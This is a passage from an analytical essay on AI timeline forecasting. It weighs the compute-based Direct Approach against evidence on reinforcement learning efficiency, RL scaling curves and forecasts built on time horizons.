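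Epoch AI calls it a soft upper bound and thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep learning remains the dominant approach. To allow for an overestimate, Epoch's timeline model shrinks the distance between each requirement and 10^25 operations to five sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30.

A reader of Barnett's essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* thought its estimates were still much too high. The reader considered imitation a very inefficient way to train powerful AI and expected developers to move on to something better. Barnett replied that the published distribution was not a personal forecast. Barnett's own estimate was centred on 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and had already been lowered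 because the method gives an upper bound. Developers did move beyond imitation by adding reinforcement learning, so the reader was right that the estimates were too high.

Even as an upper bound, the method has a weakness in how it models the human judge. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over an 8,800-token paper is 88 nats. An ideal judge would usually identify the author within a paragraph or two, so the model passes only because the human judge is slow. The method applies a single slowdown factor to all the clues that the human misses, whether they are habits of punctuation or subtle errors in the argument, though only the errors would suggest that the model is not a competent scientist.

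Sempere doubts the slowdown factor for other reasons. Judges who knew that they updated too slowly could correct for it, and real judges probably also take some clues as evidence for the wrong side. Sempere adds that a model could be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like an image generator that draws a hand with six fingers. One such mistake would immediately raise the judge's confidence far above the chosen level, which the formula assumes does not happen.

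The loss also measures only how well the model predicts what humans write, and does not directly measure how often the model writes things that no human would.

### Discoveries and the distribution of past papers

A commenter on Barnett's 2023 summary of the method made the more basic objection that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so they are not samples from the distribution of past papers. By this argument, a model that matched that distribution perfectly might only be good at coherently restating what people already know.

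Barnett called this a good point and replied that the method is meant to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, not how hard it is to copy a particular distribution. Barnett cited as evidence that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems. On this view, a model learns the skills that people used to write its training text, and those skills also work on new problems.

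The 2026 results support part of this reply, since language models have now proved theorems that were in no training text. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success does not show that imitation alone would have been enough. FunSearch's results with an untuned base model are better evidence for Barnett, though they depended on a search program and an exact score.

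To apply the judge's formula to language, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that text is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics do not change over time and that one long sample is representative of the whole. Sempere also wonders whether this holds for texts that contain new discoveries, since a model has no future papers in its training data. Results from the historical models suggest the problem is substantial. Talkie's average surprise was about 40% higher on text written after its cutoff than on text written before it, although differences between the two sets of texts may explain some of this.

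These forecasts also depend on which text is used to measure loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to general internet text, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting recipes or sports reports better, without getting better at science. Barnett acknowledged this limitation and hoped someone would measure scaling on scientific text.

Another commenter doubted that a finished paper is the right length to use. The equations that describe a physical law are short, but the reasoning needed to find them is much longer. Claude's August work on the Riemann hypothesis took 31 million tokens, about 3,500 times the length of the paper in the worked example. If a model had to write like a human over that length, the formula implies it would need about 10^23 times as much compute. Claude clearly did not need that much, because its working notes only had to lead to a correct proof.

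Barnett also agreed with commenters that science requires experiments and that good reasoning might not transform the economy immediately. The method could therefore predict transformative AI too early, even if it were exactly right about reasoning.

### Success before the threshold

Current models have almost certainly not reached the loss in the worked example. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts Grok 3, one of the largest models of early 2025, at over 10^26 training operations. Suppose larger training runs since then and better algorithms since 2022 have together multiplied effective compute by 300. The strongest models would still need about 20,000 times as much effective compute to reach that loss with the original constants, and about 100 times as much with the corrected ones.

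These research results are consistent with the Direct Approach, which gives an upper bound and so allows models to succeed earlier. Only a model that reached the threshold and still could not do the research would refute the bound. But the results show that the bound can be far too high for particular kinds of research, which makes it a poor guide to when models will be able to do them. The method's estimate for transformative AI could still be closer, because transformative AI is a broader target than proving theorems.

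Reinforcement learning can even improve a model's research while raising its loss on human text. Suppose that 30% of the people who write about a problem give the right answer and 70% give a popular wrong one. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the two answers in the same proportions, and its average loss on the human answers is 0.61 nats, the lowest possible. Training with a checker then raises its probability of answering correctly to 99%. The model is now right more than three times as often, but its average loss on the human answers has risen to 3.2 nats. An ideal judge could usually tell it from a human after one or two answers.

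The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model writes a correct proof of 17 million lines that no judge would mistake for a human mathematician's work. A forecaster who tracked only how well models predict human text could therefore miss an improvement in research or record it as a decline. The useful quantity for forecasting is the base model's loss before reinforcement learning, and how informative it is depends on where the research ability comes from.

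### How the source of the ability changes the date

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out latent ability, pretraining loss remains a good measure of what models can do. Better elicitation then makes capabilities appear earlier without changing the trend. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A forecaster could move the predicted dates 20 months earlier and keep extrapolating the loss.

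Even then, the date has a wide margin of error. The Coverage Principle shows that two models with the same loss can differ greatly in their coverage of good answers, and nobody knows how much ability remains to be drawn out. The failure of the superior-author prompt also shows that people may be unable to use an ability for years after the loss has fallen far enough to produce it. In that case, when they can use it depends on when somebody invents the right training method.

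If pretraining gives a model component skills and reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, a forecast needs both the pretraining loss and the amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues give a small example from chess, where their formula predicts a model's score from both. In that case, a forecast based on loss alone will predict new abilities too late while reinforcement learning is growing quickly from a small base. Once that growth slows, a forecast that extrapolates from the fast years will predict them too early.

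If reinforcement learning adds the ability to do research, pretraining loss can only help forecast when a model will be good enough to earn its first rewards. How soon it can do research after that depends on how much practice developers can provide and how well they can check the results. Models would first learn to do research that a computer can check. Fields where each check takes months of laboratory work could lag far behind, even with the same base model.

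The upper bound holds in all three cases if its premise is true, because a model that perfectly imitates scientists can do what they do, regardless of how other models learned to do it. How far the actual requirement falls below the bound depends on where the ability comes from.

### Information per attempt

Both explanations that give reinforcement learning a creative role need an estimate of how much more it can contribute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the computation it uses. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a single right-or-wrong mark, which provides at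 most one bit. For tasks that take a person hours, Ord guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens. By these figures, reinforcement learning provides between tens of thousands and millions of times less information per token than pretraining.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million reinforcement learning attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits, while its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens carried about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning still raised its AIME 2024 score by 62 points. So few bits could not have taught the model much new mathematics, but they could have been enough to teach it which of its existing habits to use and in what order. This favours the explanations in which pretraining supplied at least the component skills.

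Ord warns that a model may learn less than these limits allow. The bits also differ in value, since success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment is of little use. At Chinchilla's size, the Hoffmann formula gives a loss of about 2.8 bits per token, but only about 0.36 bits of it are reducible. This suggests how much of the 3 bits to discount. Rewards for partial success could also carry more than one bit per attempt.

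### The price of more reinforcement learning

Information is only an indirect guide to performance, so Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), also used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to scaling. On AIME, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, so it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more thinking.

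Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining, the typical step between GPT generations up to GPT-4, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. Ord concludes that the same improvement would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining increases the total cost by only 9%, but once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, Ord expected a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

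Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The chain of comparisons also assumes that thinking time can replace training, which is true only if the less-trained model can use that time. A base model that starts repeating itself after a few thousand tokens gains nothing from a million. On tasks that need long, organised work, the earlier model may never match the later one, however long it thinks, so the exchange rate may be meaningless.

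### Curves that level off

A direct way to look for limits is to keep training and watch the score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 2, the model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

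The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. In a separate comparison with other published training recipes, the paper's recipe had the highest fitted ceiling, a score of 61% on held-out problems from the same collection.

Such a ceiling applies to one model and one training recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. This supports a forecast with two inputs, because better pretraining seems to raise both the speed of learning and the level at which it stops. The training also reused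 the same roughly 53,000 problems, so the curves do not show where a model would level off if developers kept supplying new and harder ones.

It is also unclear how far anyone can extrapolate such curves. Cheng and colleagues found that the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted their training runs almost perfectly. The straight line has no ceiling, so the two fits give very different forecasts at much higher compute. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less reliable in programming and planning, whereas a timeline forecast requires extrapolating over several factors of ten.

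### Has reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining?

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that reasoning training would soon stop using so little compute. According to The Decoder's account of the analysis, reasoning training typically used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, 100 to 1,000 times less than the largest training runs, but this was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate it would catch up within about a year, and its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

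At least one developer reported catching up much sooner. In July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 included a chart that Ord interprets as showing equal compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining. For R1-Zero, released six months earlier, Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

The evidence from 2026 is patchy. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing agency's blog, reports that the software company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The article claims that the same is now true of frontier laboratories, but a specialised coding model is weak evidence for that. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o,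 so all the gains over 18 months came from later training. This does not show how much compute that training used.

Comparisons also depend on whether compute is measured in chip time or operations. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of their time generating text. If a laboratory uses equal chip time for both, reinforcement learning may involve only about half as many operations as pretraining. Reinforcement learning compute has probably caught up with pretraining compute, or nearly so, at some developers, but nobody outside the largest laboratories can confirm this for their newest models.

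The answer affects forecast dates, as a rough calculation shows. Ord's exchange rate equates a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning with about 2.2 times more pretraining. Suppose pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the two kinds of gain multiply, and a forecaster thinks a target needs the equivalent of a million times more pretraining.

| Growth of reinforcement learning | Combined growth per year, as pretraining | Years to the target |
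|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 4 times | 10.0 |
| Tenfold every four months | 40 times | 3.7 |
| Fourfold a year | 6.3 times | 7.5 |

If a forecaster extrapolated the rate of progress from the catch-up years, reaching the target after those years ended would take twice as long as predicted. A forecaster who ignored reinforcement learning would predict a date two and a half years too late, even if progress continued at the slower rate that followed the catch-up.

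If developers caught up in 2025 or early 2026, progress should have slowed by now, but Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no slowdown up to mid-2026. Developers may have caught up later than the Grok 4 chart suggests, or Ord's exchange rate may be too pessimistic. Renewed growth in pretraining could also have offset the expected slowdown, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back its pretraining.

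### Forecasts from measured performance

Newer timeline models mostly extrapolate what AI systems can do rather than how well they predict text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a timelines forecast with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. One of the forecast's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could do the work of the best programmers. The group's December 2025 model ties the time horizon to effective compute, so forecast progress slows if compute growth slows. Other forecasters extrapolate combined benchmark scores such as Epoch AI's index.

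Forecasts based on time horizons don't depend on knowing where an ability came from, because a time horizon includes the combined effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking. They would have shown the effect of reasoning models within months of their arrival, while a chart of pretraining loss would have shown nothing unusual.

Forecasts that extrapolate the trend in time horizons have to assume that the same mixture of causes will keep producing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every 129 days, as in METR's fit since 2023, they will reach a working month of 167 hours in about June 2027. If they double every 196 days, as in the fit since 2019, they will reach it in early 2028. Which rate to use depends on whether the recent acceleration was a one-time gain, and the trend alone is not enough to determine that.

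Measured performance also has no natural threshold. Nobody has derived the time horizon at which AI would transform the economy, so forecasters have to choose one by judgement. The Direct Approach has the advantage of deriving its target from a definition of human-level writing, although its inputs are uncertain.

Ord's account of information suggests a further problem for these forecasts. Pretraining covers every subject that people write about, so in the GPT-3 and GPT-4 period a higher score on one test usually came with improvements that nobody had tested. Models learn much less per token from reinforcement learning, and mostly about subjects that developers select. Ord therefore expects benchmark gains to predict a model's other abilities less well as reinforcement learning grows. The gap between the mathematical results of 2026 and the models' mediocre performance on Epoch AI's own research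 tasks fits this prediction. If that gap continues, forecasts based on mathematics and programming will give dates that are too early for research in general.
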